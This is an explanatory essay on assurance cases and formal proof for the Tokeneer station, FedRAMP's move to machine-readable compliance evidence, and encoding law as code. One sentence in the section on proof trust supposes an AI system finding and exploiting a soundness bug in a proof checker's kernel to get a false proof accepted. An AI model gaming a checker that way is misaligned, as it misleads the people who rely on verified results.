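Much of the argument depends on the first line. Isabelle has proved FSFR1, but the security requirement is SFR1, and the case assumes that the two match. Foster and colleagues say that people must establish the match elsewhere, by review. An auditor who opens the document can at least see the assumption and search for others like it.

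The last line appears to be backwards. In Isabelle/SACM a source supports its target, as the proof does in the line above, so the inference should run from the verified formula to the claim that the station satisfies SFR1. Isabelle reported no error because both ends of the link exist and both are claims. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, and a human reader can easily work out the intended argument. But it is a basic logical mistake, and it passed a check by one of the most rigorous tools available because the check didn't cover the argument's logic.

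### Why a case can never be fully formalised

In an earlier version of this work, *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (2019), Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues wrote that assurance cases can "rarely" be fully formalised. A year later they wrote "never", reasoning that a formal proof is about a model and only informal methods can establish that the model is a good one. A proof can relate one formula to another, but a person has to compare a formula with what a customer wants or with a physical door.

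The case for SFR1 adapts a standard pattern for arguing by proof that a system meets a requirement. The pattern requires three claims: that the formal model of the system is valid, that the formula captures the requirement, and that the model satisfies the formula. Isabelle can check the third, but the first two normally need manual review.

Barnes and colleagues similarly say that although the developer writes the Z specification, only the customer or a trusted representative can confirm that it matches what the customer meant. The NSA did this by pairing one person fluent in Z with a few who knew the problem. They add that, with good teaching, people can learn to read Z adequately in a few days, although much depends on the accompanying English text.

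### Do formal arguments pay?

Proving that a model of a door lock satisfies a formula is a fairly standard use of formal methods. Some researchers want to go further and express the assurance argument itself in logic, and there is a long-running dispute about whether that is worth the effort.

Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, argues for using proof checkers on assurance cases. Real assurance cases often run to thousands of pages. He distinguishes logic doubt, about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, from epistemic doubt, about whether the premises are accurate and complete. A proof checker can largely remove logic doubt, which would let reviewers concentrate on epistemic doubt.

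Rushby tried this on a short published argument about a control system with three hazards. The argument's last paragraph said that the developers had built the software to the required integrity levels, which are grades of rigour. As soon as he began to formalise the argument, Rushby saw that nothing connected this paragraph to the hazards, and he had to write the missing rule himself. He also proposed giving every premise p a switch d, so that the premise becomes "if not d, then p". A reviewer who doubts p can turn the switch on, rerun the proof and see which conclusions no longer follow.

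Rushby's evidence that human review is unreliable comes from a 2006 study by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. They examined three real safety cases: one for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, one for managing the whole of European airspace, and one for a nuclear waste store in Swiss clay. Two reviewers read each argument independently, then agreed on which of their objections were sound. Of the 45 fallacies that remained, both reviewers had spotted only 8. Even the Swiss case, which both found the most convincing, contained two fallacies.

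The count of 45 fallacies should be interpreted with some caution. The reviewers were not experts in aviation or nuclear waste, and for the two airspace cases they read only the diagrams, which totaled eleven pages. Fifteen of the fallacies were the same bad inference repeated throughout one argument. One reviewer flagged every instance while the other stopped after the first few, which explains much of their disagreement.

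In *Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution In Search of a Problem?* (2015), Graydon asked how a proof checker would have handled those 45. He distinguished formal fallacies, which are visible in an argument's form even if meaningless symbols replace the words, from informal ones, which depend on meaning. None of the seven types that Greenwell and colleagues found was strictly formal.

| Fallacy | Number | Why a proof checker can miss it |
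|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | The author can assert the bad step as a rule |
| Misleading or ambiguous language | 10 | The English that defines a symbol can be ambiguous |
| Omitting key evidence | 5 | The checker doesn't know which evidence matters |
| Red herring | 5 | The author can write a rule that makes an irrelevant premise count |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 | The checker can't tell whether a list is complete |
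| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | The author can assert that the conclusion follows |
| Inferring a property of the whole from its parts | 2 | The checker doesn't know how the real parts interact |

Graydon gives the example of a fictional company called Desert Bank. Banks are next to rivers, and Desert Bank is a bank, so Desert Bank is next to a river. A logic program accepts this argument even though it uses "bank" in two different senses.

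Graydon also searched four digital libraries, selecting 72 candidates and narrowing them to 20 papers that proposed or discussed formal assurance arguments. None offered substantial evidence of a benefit. Only one tried to show that formal fallacies were a problem in safety arguments, and it cited Greenwell and colleagues, who had left formal ones out of their list of 33 fallacies because they thought them unlikely to appear in such arguments. He noted that formalising an argument adds cost and that many managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors can't read formal logic. If their confusion caused more mistakes than the checker caught, formalisation could make systems less safe.

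This is a strong objection to Rushby's use of the 2006 study. The study shows that reviewers disagree, but they disagree about flaws that his tools would not find either. The objection also weakens the promise of saving reviewers' time. Graydon gives the example of a program's running time, measured on the false assumption that nothing interrupts it. This premise looks like a problem, but a reviewer must see how the argument uses it to judge whether the argument is sound, so people would still have to read the formal part.

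One reply to Graydon is that much of the benefit comes from writing the formal version rather than from checking it. Rushby found the stray paragraph before he had run any proof, and Barnes (2011), in *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods*, makes the same point about Tokeneer's specification. Graydon accepts that formalisation might force an author to state a doubtful step openly, though he points out that the tool can't judge the step. For example, the 15 repeated inferences would probably all cite one rule in a formal version, roughly "if people have specified the training, the training is valid", and a reviewer could reject that rule once instead of looking for each use of it across nine pages.

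To address the worry about readers, Isabelle/SACM instead leaves the argument in English and formalises only the parts that suit logic. Isabelle therefore does not check the English part for logical errors, as the backwards inference shows. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, suggest using software to help reviewers look for fallacies, since manual review is slow and needs expensive experts.

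The two sides are closer than Graydon's subtitle suggests. Rushby wrote in 2010 that the value of formal checking depends on whether unsound reasoning is a real danger in safety cases, and he called for experiments, for which Graydon credits him. Graydon describes some that would be cheap to run. In one, a group of volunteers would review an argument for informal fallacies only and another group would review it for both formal and informal fallacies, while the experimenters measured the time each took and counted the formal fallacies that people missed. Foster and colleagues report no trial of this sort. Until someone runs one, Graydon seems right about the evidence, and an auditor has little reason to demand that a whole argument be written in formal logic. The auditor could much more easily justify asking for a machine-checked proof of a narrow technical claim.

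### Defects found after verification

Praxis and the NSA released all of Tokeneer's documents and code in 2008, and many researchers have examined them since. By 2011, according to Barnes, they had found five defects in the core software. Two were harmless in the program as it stood, and three were potential security holes. Newer versions of the tools, on their strictest settings, would have caught one of the three. Finishing the proofs of the security requirements would have caught another, and checking which lines of code the tests ran could have caught the last. At least two of the three were in places that the original checks hadn't covered.

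A 2010 paper by Moy and Wallenburg reported 20 new problems, half of which could lead to system failure, according to an email from Derek Jones that Thomas (2017) quotes in *Bursting the formal methods bubble*. Jones doesn't say how many were in the core. Praxis also wrote 3,697 lines of supporting software without formal methods, and Barnes counted only five defects in the core a year later, so most of the 20 were probably elsewhere or too minor for her to include. Jones suspects that the original defect count was low because hardly anyone had used the software in earnest. Thomas, whose company had done the work, replies that it may be the most analysed code ever. Both could be right, since analysis and daily use tend to expose different faults.

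*Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (Moy, 2018) describes later verification of the code, which reduced the number of checks that the tools could not prove from 234 to 39. "Fully verified" includes those 39, which people reviewed and accepted by hand. The tool now automatically checks one rule about the audit log that Praxis had justified in a written note. The team also planted four vulnerabilities, including a back door, and the tool detected all of them. This is encouraging, though the company that makes the tool chose the vulnerabilities.

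### What a proof leaves to trust

Somebody who accepts the proof of SFR1 still has to trust the program that checked it. Proof assistants such as Isabelle limit this risk by passing every proof through a small core, called the kernel, so that mistakes elsewhere in the software can't produce a false theorem. But a mistake in the kernel itself, called a soundness bug, could let the program accept a proof of a false statement. People using AI found soundness bugs in the kernel of Lean, another proof assistant, and Lean's release notes record the fixes made in 2026. A human author is unlikely to stumble on a bug like this, but an AI system that searches for any proof the checker will accept might well find one. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker is a good precaution.

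The formal statement is probably a bigger risk. SFR6 allows the station's configuration to change only if an administrator is logged on. The formula proved in Isabelle rules out changes only when no administrator's token is present, so it doesn't cover the case where a token is in the reader but nobody has logged on. SFR2, which limits the hours at which the door may open, has a worse problem. Its original formal version refers to an operation during which the station's internal clock never advances, so a property about the passage of time can be trivially true of it. A less careful team might have reported SFR2 as another theorem, but Foster and colleagues noticed the problem and left it unproved. They proved three of the six requirements.

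The proof is also about a model. The team translated the Z specification into Isabelle by hand, and they think it may be possible to prove the two versions equivalent, but they haven't done so. They did not cover the later design or the SPARK program, so their theorem about SFR1 would still hold if the code contained a mistake. Praxis had verified parts of the code separately, with other tools, and an auditor who wanted a complete chain from requirement to program would have to check how these pieces fit together.

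Finally, the model has to match the system in use. Tokeneer was never deployed, since the NSA built it as a test bed. Simulators replaced the door, card reader, fingerprint scanner and cryptography. In a real building, the scanner might accept a rubber copy of a finger, and the station would then unlock the door without violating the theorem. A stranger could also follow an authorised user through the open door, which none of the six requirements forbids. The pattern behind the case for SFR1 requires a claim that the model is valid, but the printed argument has no such claim, perhaps because it belongs in another part of the case. Isabelle did not report it missing.

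## Compliance evidence as data: US federal cloud security

A company that sells cloud software to US government agencies may have to address several hundred security requirements for a system its engineers change every week. Nobody expects formal proofs like Tokeneer's at that scale, so the company collects evidence that its protections exist and work. For decades that evidence has mostly been prose, but the government is now trying to get it as data, some of it directly from the running system.

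The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has run a common process for assessing cloud services since 2011, so that agencies can reuse one another's work. Its older route, Rev5, relies on a catalogue of controls (required safeguards) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The provider writes a system security plan explaining how it implements each control. The plan often runs to 800 to 1,000 pages or more, according to Teuscher's *Automating the RMF* (2025). An independent assessor audits the system, and an agency then decides whether to authorise its use.

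The government has long had doubts about such plans. In 1988 it told agencies to write them and send them to the body that became NIST. In RFC-0024, a January 2026 proposal, FedRAMP says that NIST reviewed the plans in 1990 and could not tell whether they were real planning tools or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement". FedRAMP thinks today's plans are at best slightly better than the template NIST published in 1998. One person still writes a narrative for each control and another reads it, with no link between the text and the system.

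### One control as structured data

The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is NIST's attempt to turn these documents into data. It has formats for catalogues of controls, selections from a catalogue, security plans, and assessment plans and results. Files can be written in JSON, XML or YAML, which are common text formats for structured data.

Take control IA-2(1), which requires multi-factor authentication for privileged accounts. In other words, administrators need more than a password to log in. In a traditional plan, the provider might answer: "Administrators log in through the company's identity provider with a password and a security key." (An identity provider is a service that handles logins for many applications.) In simplified form, the same answer in an OSCAL plan looks like this:

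```
implemented-requirements:
  - uuid: 5d1c
    control-id: ia-2.1
    by-components:
      - uuid: 91f7
        component-uuid: 8a40
        description: Administrators log in through the company's
          identity provider with a password and a security key.
        implementation-status:
          state: implemented
```

The identifier `8a40` refers to the identity provider, which the plan describes elsewhere. If the company replaces its identity provider, a program can use the identifier to list every control that relied on the old one, which would be tedious in a 900-page Word document.

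A validator first checks that the file is well formed, since a misplaced bracket can make the rest unreadable. It then compares the file with a schema, a formal description of which fields must be present and what type of value each may hold. NIST publishes schemas for this purpose. Further constraints cover cross-references. One in NIST's *Complete v1.2.2 XML Metaschema Reference* requires any party named as responsible for an action to appear in the file's own list of parties.

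Without the words "and a security key", the description would no longer meet the control, but the file would still be valid because the schema requires a description and puts no condition on its meaning. Validation checks only the file's form, which is the first of the four questions at the start.

NIST explains that the section describing an OSCAL document has few required fields, and that authors can add optional fields and extensions. Two tools may therefore produce valid files that arrange the same facts differently. Some software, such as the open-source tool Lula, connects the file to the system. Lula runs executable checks alongside OSCAL entries and compares the results with those of an earlier assessment. The quality of the evidence then depends on those checks, which someone has to write and review separately.

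### Why nobody submitted it

FedRAMP says it processed more than 100 Rev5 authorizations in 2025 "without a single submission that used OSCAL". Formal participants in the first pilot of its newer route, 20x, had to submit machine-readable files, but none used OSCAL either.

FedRAMP attributes this to a lack of interest from industry, but its own choices probably contributed. OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026), a presentation by a body that promotes the format, reports that providers sent in the first OSCAL submissions in 2022. FedRAMP's programme office then made a "fresh start" with OSCAL in 2024 and shut the effort down in 2025. A provider that year had little to gain from converting its plan. The Foundation also collected complaints that OSCAL was too complex and very difficult to adopt, that its flexibility created ambiguity, and that there were too few tools.

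Providers also had no reason to submit files that agencies lacked the software to read, and agencies had no reason to build that software until providers submitted files. FedRAMP decided to end this deadlock by requiring providers to submit them.

### From RFC-0024 to the final rules

RFC-0024 would have required every new Rev5 package to be machine-readable from 30 September 2026, with no grace period. Certified providers would have had to convert their existing packages at their next annual assessment, and would have lost their certification if they still hadn't complied by 30 September 2027. Providers could have used OSCAL or any other public-domain format that at least five certified providers agreed to maintain.

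The proposal also distinguished machine-readable files, which a person may have typed by hand, from "deterministic telemetry", meaning facts that software collects directly from an authoritative source and that someone else could reproduce. Output from generative AI does not qualify as telemetry. The proposal required providers to adopt machine-readable formats but only recommended telemetry. FedRAMP also proposed a warning on hand-drawn diagrams, describing them as "artisanal artifacts" that may be unreliable.

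Most commenters objected to the complexity, and nearly all wanted more time. FedRAMP conceded both points in its *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (Notice 0009, March 2026). It now planned to require comprehensive machine-readable data only from services in Class D, the class for the most sensitive uses. (FedRAMP has replaced its old impact levels with four classes: A for entry-level certifications, B for low, C for moderate and D for high.) The other classes could supply most of their material as semi-structured text. Class D providers would update their files twice a year; RFC-0024 had given them until the end of the month after each significant change. FedRAMP also declined to build conversion software, which would need a budget increase of three to five times or more, and left the job to industry and groups such as the OSCAL Foundation.

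The Consolidated Rules for 2026, which FedRAMP released on 24 June, settled the matter differently again. The main dates for Rev5 changed as follows.

| | RFC-0024, January 2026 (proposal) | Notice 0009, March 2026 (expected outcome) | Consolidated Rules, June 2026 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New submissions | Machine-readable package from 30 September 2026 | Classes A to C: semi-structured text from 1 January 2027. Class D: machine-readable data from 1 May 2027 | Classes B to D: Security Decision Record in JSON from 1 January 2027 |
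| Services already certified | First annual assessment after 30 September 2026 | Next annual assessment from 1 November 2027 | From 1 August 2027, with grace until the first independent assessment that starts after that date |

The September 2026 deadline therefore never took effect. The Security Decision Record in the last column replaces the security plan. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires providers to supply the record both as JSON and in a human-readable form. This requirement restores some of what was dropped in the notice, because it covers Classes B and C as well as D, and some of its dates are earlier. But for each control, the provider must give only "short and simple high-level summaries", a status such as "Implemented" or "Planned", and the assessor's findings, so much of the JSON is likely to be prose in labelled fields.

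FedRAMP's rules for agencies also require them to have compliance software that can read and produce both OSCAL and JSON (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP's public change log records a free schema validator on 15 July 2026, a day after corrections to the schemas, which were then three weeks old (FedRAMP, 2026). Before the corrections, a provider's file may have failed because of an error in the schema rather than in the file.

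Rev5 has little time left to benefit from this, because FedRAMP will stop taking applications for new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027 (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026).

### Key Security Indicators

In March 2025, FedRAMP announced 20x, a new authorization route that would rely on automation from the start. 20x replaces the control-by-control narrative with Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of security outcomes. One such outcome is that automation securely manages the life cycle of all accounts. The provider decides how to achieve and demonstrate each outcome.

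The number of indicators has changed several times. Teuscher counted 51 in the first pilot, grouped under seven headings. By May 2026 there were 60, and FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) reports that a preview of the new rules cut them to 46. Ten of the 14 removed were administrative duties, such as keeping an inbox for security messages, and FedRAMP moved them into its ordinary rules. It also merged four indicators on training into one and folded one on login into another. FedRAMP warns that the small total can mislead, because more than 150 other rules also apply.

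How much a provider must automate depends on its class. FedRAMP (2026) recommends at least one automated method of checking each indicator for Class B, and requires at least two for Class C and four for Class D. Class C providers must also supply at least six months of past results, or agree to build that history if the service is too new to have it. A company applying for certification must have confirmed the state of its service within the previous seven days.

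### Checking how people log in

FedRAMP's *Identity and Access Management* (2026) contains the current indicator for logins, KSI-IAM-APM. Under it, providers are to use secure passwordless methods "when feasible" and otherwise strong passwords with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. FedRAMP links this indicator to 17 controls in NIST's catalogue, including IA-2(1), the control in the OSCAL example.

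Ordinary multi-factor authentication is open to phishing. An attacker sets up a fake login page, collects the victim's password and six-digit code, and enters both on the real site within seconds. A passkey or a hardware security key prevents this because the device signs a challenge tied to the site's address, so the real site rejects a signature made for the fake one.

Suppose a provider has 412 staff accounts. It could write a query that asks the identity provider how each account can log in:

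```
check(account):
    for each login method enabled on the account:
        if method is a passkey or smart card:     continue
        if method is a password plus security key
           and account is on exceptions_list:     continue
        return FAIL
    return PASS
```

A scheduled job runs the query every morning and saves the result:

```
indicator: KSI-IAM-APM
source: identity_provider
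collected: 2026-12-01 06:00 UTC
accounts_checked: 412
passkey_or_smart_card: 371
password_and_security_key: 38
failed: 3
```

This is far better evidence than the sentence in the OSCAL plan. The data comes from the system that controls the logins, it is only a few hours old, and an assessor can rerun the query. If an engineer enables text-message codes for one account, the count of failures will go up the next morning.

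The query still contains several decisions that belong to the encoding gap. The exceptions list stands in for "when feasible", and somebody at the company decides who goes on it. The programmer also counted only staff, although "user" in the indicator might include the government employees who log in as customers. It is also unclear how to interpret three failures out of 412. In the first pilot, providers had to mark each item True, False or Partial. An attacker could take over the whole service despite a 99.3% pass rate if one of the three failing accounts can administer it.

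A Class C provider needs a second automated method, and the obvious choice is to search the login records for anyone who got in with a password alone. The first query reads only the login settings, so this search could reveal an old application that ignores them. Assessors have to distinguish verification from validation in the same way. In an example from FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), the provider verifies that firewall rules are in place, and then validates that the firewall is blocking traffic.

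Both queries would miss an administrator's account that exists only on a database server, because both rely on the identity provider, which has never handled that account's password. FedRAMP's minimum of two or four methods does not ensure that the checks are independent. A comparison with a separate inventory of servers would be more useful than another query to the identity provider.

Account recovery is another weakness. If an attacker phones the help desk, poses as an employee and persuades somebody to register a new passkey for the attacker, the account will still pass both checks because its only login method is a passkey.

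Other indicators are harder to automate. One calls for "appropriately secure" authentication of automated accounts, and another covers the review of staff training. A program can count how many people finished a course, but a person has to review the course to judge whether it was effective.

### The pilots and the first certifications

The first pilot ran from April to September 2025 and tested the indicators on low-impact services. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports 26 complete packages, of which the programme reviewed only 13 before the phase ended. It attributes the shortfall to unexpected demand, and a government shutdown then delayed the remaining reviews. The recap doesn't give the total number of authorizations, but *FedRAMP 20x Pilot* (2026), a guide by the vendor Knox Systems, reports 12.

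A package had to contain the status of every indicator, supporting evidence, the assessor's verification and a schema explaining the data. Because each provider could design its own, the quality ranged from "extremely high" to "terribly confusing". The largest group of participants sold compliance software and similar tools. These companies are unusually well equipped to automate their own compliance, so the pilot is weak evidence of how an ordinary software firm would cope.

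The second pilot, for moderate-impact services, ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP limited entry mainly to providers that had passed the first phase, AI services that had been given priority, and certain tools that agencies badly needed. It granted the first authorizations on 6 March, and six more providers had theirs by 27 April, according to FedRAMP's recap (2026). Reviews went faster when files followed a consistent schema, when the provider had clearly defined what would count as a failure, and when the assessor had read the code behind the checks.

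Applications under the final rules opened in August 2026. The AI search company Perplexity earned the first full Class C certification, as Will reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (2026). At the start of November, there were also seven Class A certifications, and 12 Class B and about 14 Class C certifications left over from the pilots. Nearly 100 more products had begun the process. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot products widely, but admits it lacks the data to show this.

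### What changes for an auditor

The effect of machine-readable formats on review time is hard to establish. In June 2025, FedRAMP (2025) reported that its final reviews of Rev5 packages took 30 days or less from submission to authorization, and in December FedRAMP (2025) was still beating its 30-day target. Nobody submitted a plan in OSCAL that year, so a machine-readable format can't have been the reason for the quick reviews.

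The 20x figures do not show a faster final review. Applications for Class C opened on 31 August and FedRAMP announced Perplexity's certification on 2 November, so the review took at most about nine weeks. The comparison with Rev5 slightly disadvantages 20x, because a Rev5 package reaches FedRAMP only after an agency has reviewed it, whereas 20x needs no sponsoring agency. Any large time saving would come earlier, in the months when a provider writes its plan and an assessor checks it.

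Teuscher thinks 20x does save time and money at those earlier stages. He led several submissions to the first pilot, with one or two full-time engineers who used AI tools and built on previous audits. Most of the evidence came through automated processes, and a data file replaced the long narratives. His claim is plausible, and his account is useful for understanding how the work is done. But he gives no hours or costs for either route, and some of the work had already been done for the earlier audits. He was also a participant, and had previously worked for a compliance software vendor. FedRAMP's recaps don't give hours or costs either. In January 2026, the programme consulted the public on reporting assessment costs. Cost figures for both routes would be much more informative than testimonials.

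The case for fresher evidence is stronger. Under Rev5, an assessor might read in March about a setting that an engineer had changed in January. Class C providers under 20x must include daily results for up to the past year. An assessor can therefore see that a protection failed for three weeks in the summer, which a yearly inspection could easily miss if the protection worked on the day of the audit.

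The checks can also go out of date. Independent assessors only have to examine the indicators once a year. If a provider edits its login query and accidentally leaves out contractors, the check may keep producing newly dated passing results every day until the next assessment. In the meantime, catching the error is up to the provider that made it, because the provider is responsible for keeping its automation accurate.

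Much of the assessor's job therefore shifts from reading plans to reading queries. FedRAMP requires the Security Decision Record to include verification that the automation is "accurate and sufficient" for each indicator. Assessors must examine the protections themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and may not rely on documents or screenshots. They should also question the provider's engineers and test the answers through independent research. Checking data against a schema cannot replace this work, which FedRAMP calls "expert qualitative assessment".

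Reviewing a provider's automated checks takes different skills from a traditional audit, and the assessors in the second pilot were unsure how deeply to test. FedRAMP makes this harder by letting providers design their own checks. The division of labour is still better than in the drone case, where one team wrote both the safety case and the rules for checking it. Under FedRAMP, the government writes the indicator, the provider writes the query, and an outside assessor reviews the query. But two providers can report success on the same indicator after running quite different tests, so an agency that wants to compare them has to find out what each test did.

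### Controls for AI systems

Several of the services in 20x are AI products, including ChatGPT, which has a pilot certification for Class C. The indicators cover the security of the cloud service, such as who can log in, how its network restricts traffic and whether it logs changes. They don't cover whether the model gives correct answers or helps people do dangerous things, so certification isn't evidence that the model is safe.

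NIST has been working on control overlays that adapt its existing catalogue to AI uses such as generative assistants and agents. They too are mainly about security. OSCAL can represent an overlay as a "profile", a file that selects controls from a catalogue and modifies them. Users told the OSCAL Foundation that support for overlays was critical. It is unclear whether NIST has published the AI overlays in OSCAL. If they were available in that format, providers could load the controls into their compliance software without retyping them, but would still have to write a test for each control.

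## Law written as code: taxes, welfare debts and derivatives reporting

FedRAMP lets two cloud providers test the same requirement in different ways. A tax office or welfare agency has less freedom, because two people in the same position should owe or receive the same amount. These agencies calculate payments for millions of people by computer, so their programmers have been translating law into code for decades, often in code that outsiders can't check. Researchers have been looking for ways to make the translation more faithful and easier to inspect.

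### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated a large part of the 1981 act into Prolog, a logic programming language. Under the act's first clause, a person born in the United Kingdom after the act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent is a citizen or is settled in the country. As a logic program, this becomes something like:

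```
british_citizen(X) :-
    born_in_uk(X),
    birth_date(X, D),
    on_or_after_commencement(D),
    qualifying_parent(X, D).
```

Like s(CASP), the program works backwards from a query and can explain its answer. It also asks the user for any facts it lacks.

The act contains open-textured terms such as "good character", which the team didn't try to define. The program assumes that the vague condition holds and gives a qualified answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Somebody still has to judge his character, and the answer includes that judgement as an explicit condition instead of concealing it in a number.

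The clause on abandoned babies was harder to code. The act treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A programmer might code "the contrary" using negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if it can't be proved. If nobody knew who the parents were, the program would fail to prove that either qualified, conclude that neither did, and refuse citizenship to the babies the clause was meant to protect. The team avoided this by having the program prompt the user directly for the negative facts, and only once both parents had been identified.

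Later sections of the act also required changes to earlier rules. A man counted as the father only of his legitimate children, but a child could become legitimate if the parents married later. Whether someone was a parent therefore depended on the date, and every rule that mentioned parents needed revising. Sergot and colleagues accept that such translation is done by trial and error, because there is no rigorous way to justify the starting rules.

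They thought that encoding could also help people draft laws. For instance, the act doesn't cover what happens if an abandoned baby's parents turn up later and neither qualifies. In that case, the program would withdraw its earlier conclusion that the child was a citizen, which Parliament may not have wanted.

### General rules and exceptions in Catala

The Prolog version was an experiment that the team never meant for official use. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) had a more practical aim. It presented a programming language for laws that amount to calculations, such as those on taxes, pensions and family benefits. The software that calculated France's income tax showed why such a language might be useful. It dated from 1990 and had 80,000 lines in the tax authority's own language, plus 6,000 in C, and only a handful of experts could audit it.

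Statutes are awkward to program because they usually state the general rule first and the exceptions later. Section 121 of the US tax code exempts the profit from selling a home if the seller owned it and lived in it for two of the previous five years. A later paragraph caps the exemption at $250,000, another raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and a third cancels the exemption if the seller has used it in the past two years.

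Catala handles this with default logic, in which a rule has the form

a : b / c

and means "if a holds, and b is consistent with everything known, conclude c". For the home sale, a is that the seller owned and lived in the house for long enough, b is that the seller hasn't used the exemption recently, and c is that the profit is exempt. Catala uses a version that also ranks the rules, so that an exception can take priority over the general case.

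Here is an invented family benefit with one exception, in a simplified form of Catala's notation.

```
Article 1. A household receives 120 euros a month for each child.

    definition benefit equals
        120 euros * number_of_children

Article 2. As an exception to Article 1, a household with an
annual income above 60,000 euros receives 60 euros for each child.

    exception definition benefit
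        under condition annual_income > 60,000 euros
        consequence equals 60 euros * number_of_children
```

A household with three children and an income of €45,000 falls under Article 1 and receives 3 × €120 = €360 a month. If its income is €72,000, the exception applies and it receives 3 × €60 = €180. At exactly €60,000 it still receives €360, because the exception requires an income above that amount.

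The code for each article sits directly beneath its text. *CUTECat* (2024), a paper on testing Catala programs, explains that this layout lets programmers and lawyers check together whether the code is faithful to the law. If the legislature amends Article 2, they know which lines to change. Lawyers also helped design the notation and preferred full words to the compact symbols programmers tend to like.

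A lawyer reading the example should ask which year "annual income" refers to. A family with three children that earned €72,000 last year and expects €30,000 this year gets €180 on one reading and €360 on the other. Catala can't resolve the ambiguity, but it requires the programmer to declare `annual_income` as an input, which is a good time to raise the question.

A programmer writing law as code must decide how to count even a phrase like "two years". The original version of Catala counted durations in days and left the programmer to convert years into days. Someone who lived in a house for exactly 730 days would meet a two-year requirement if the programmer used 730 days, but not if the period included 29 February and the programmer counted 731.

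Merigoux and colleagues used a proof assistant to prove that the core steps in converting Catala into an executable program are correct. As with Tokeneer, the proof can't show that the people who wrote the formal text understood what it represents.

### What Catala found in official software

The Catala team encoded France's family benefits and reported a bug in the official implementation. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) gives a different account, in which the Catala version matched the official benefits simulator and the missing rule was in OpenFisca, an open-source system for modelling taxes and benefits. In both accounts, a second implementation written from the legal text exposed an omission in an existing one.

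Comparing two programs reveals an error only when their answers differ, so it misses any unstated choice that both teams made the same way. The same paper describes later work by Merigoux and colleagues on French housing benefits, which uncovered many small choices of interpretation through legal analysis and interviews instead of comparing outputs.

Coppola (2026) coded competing readings of Italy's electoral law and ran them on the 2022 votes. The readings produced different lists of elected deputies. One matched the official result, which is good evidence of how officials read the law but much weaker evidence that they read it correctly.

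### Do different people write the same code?

Witt, Huggins, Governatori and Buckley tested how closely different people's encodings of the same legislation agree. Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi believe this was the first such experiment (*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, 2025). Three legally trained research assistants, who already worked together on coding legislation, separately encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act. In the first week they encoded exceptions for uses such as research and parody. On average, two coders shared 4.27% of their basic terms and none of their rules. They then spent two hours agreeing on terms before encoding a new set of sections. The overlap rose to 57.64% for terms but only 1.01% for rules.

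Much of the disagreement was superficial, such as differences in capital letters and verb tenses, and the researchers removed some of it by hand. Other disagreements were about the law. One section covers "research or study", which one coder treated as a single condition and another split in two. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so splitting them was probably closer to the law.

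Bhuiyan and colleagues repeated the exercise with eight law students in Dhaka, in two groups of four. They taught the students a method for breaking sentences into standard parts, monitored them on some sections and let them work alone on others. The table shows the share of rules that matched.

| Coders and conditions | As written | After adjusting for wording |
|---|---|---|
| Three Australians, no agreed terms | 0% | 16.85% |
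| Three Australians, after agreeing on terms | 1.01% | 38.72% |
| Two groups in Dhaka, working alone | 18.05% | 37.5% |
| Two groups in Dhaka, with monitoring | 86.7% | 97.33% |

The researchers who designed the method monitored the students in the last row, and may have produced the impressive result there by steering both groups towards the same answers. The monitored sections were also different from the others. The third row is a better guide to how the method works without its designers present. Nearly two thirds of the rules in that row didn't match, even after adjusting for wording.

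None of these percentages measures how often the encodings would decide a real case differently, since two programs can share no rules and still give identical answers. A match also doesn't show that either program is correct, because both may contain the same mistake.

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, looked at correctness more directly. They asked 15 teams to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that advises people on which debts they will still owe after bankruptcy. The 25 participants were 19 computer scientists, mostly students, and six law students with professional experience. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student.

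The excerpt covers debts from fraud, child support and similar obligations, and student loans. Each debt needs a separate assessment, and lawyers don't dispute this. Only two of the 15 tools got it right. Several teams thought fraudsters could escape their debts by taking out a student loan. One team said this "doesn't seem right" but seemed to be what the text meant.

Adding a law student to a team made little difference to this kind of error. One of the six teams with a law student produced a correct structure, as did one of the nine without. The law students mostly understood the statute, but their flowcharts and outlines often left out what to do about a person with several kinds of debt. In half of the teams with a law student, that student did not help test the tool.

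The excerpt also allows a debtor to be released from a student loan for "undue hardship". None of the teams without a law student noticed that this phrase was ambiguous. Six copied it into a question for the user, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left it out, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to cancel. All six mixed teams noticed the ambiguity, but five resolved it by making the test stricter. Some replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, a clear threshold that is easier to program but would have cost debtors money, because courts have cancelled loans for people above it.

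Even so, 16 of the 19 computer scientists would have put their tool on a legal advice website, and 15 would have let court clerks record its output as the official decision. None of the six law students agreed to the second use.

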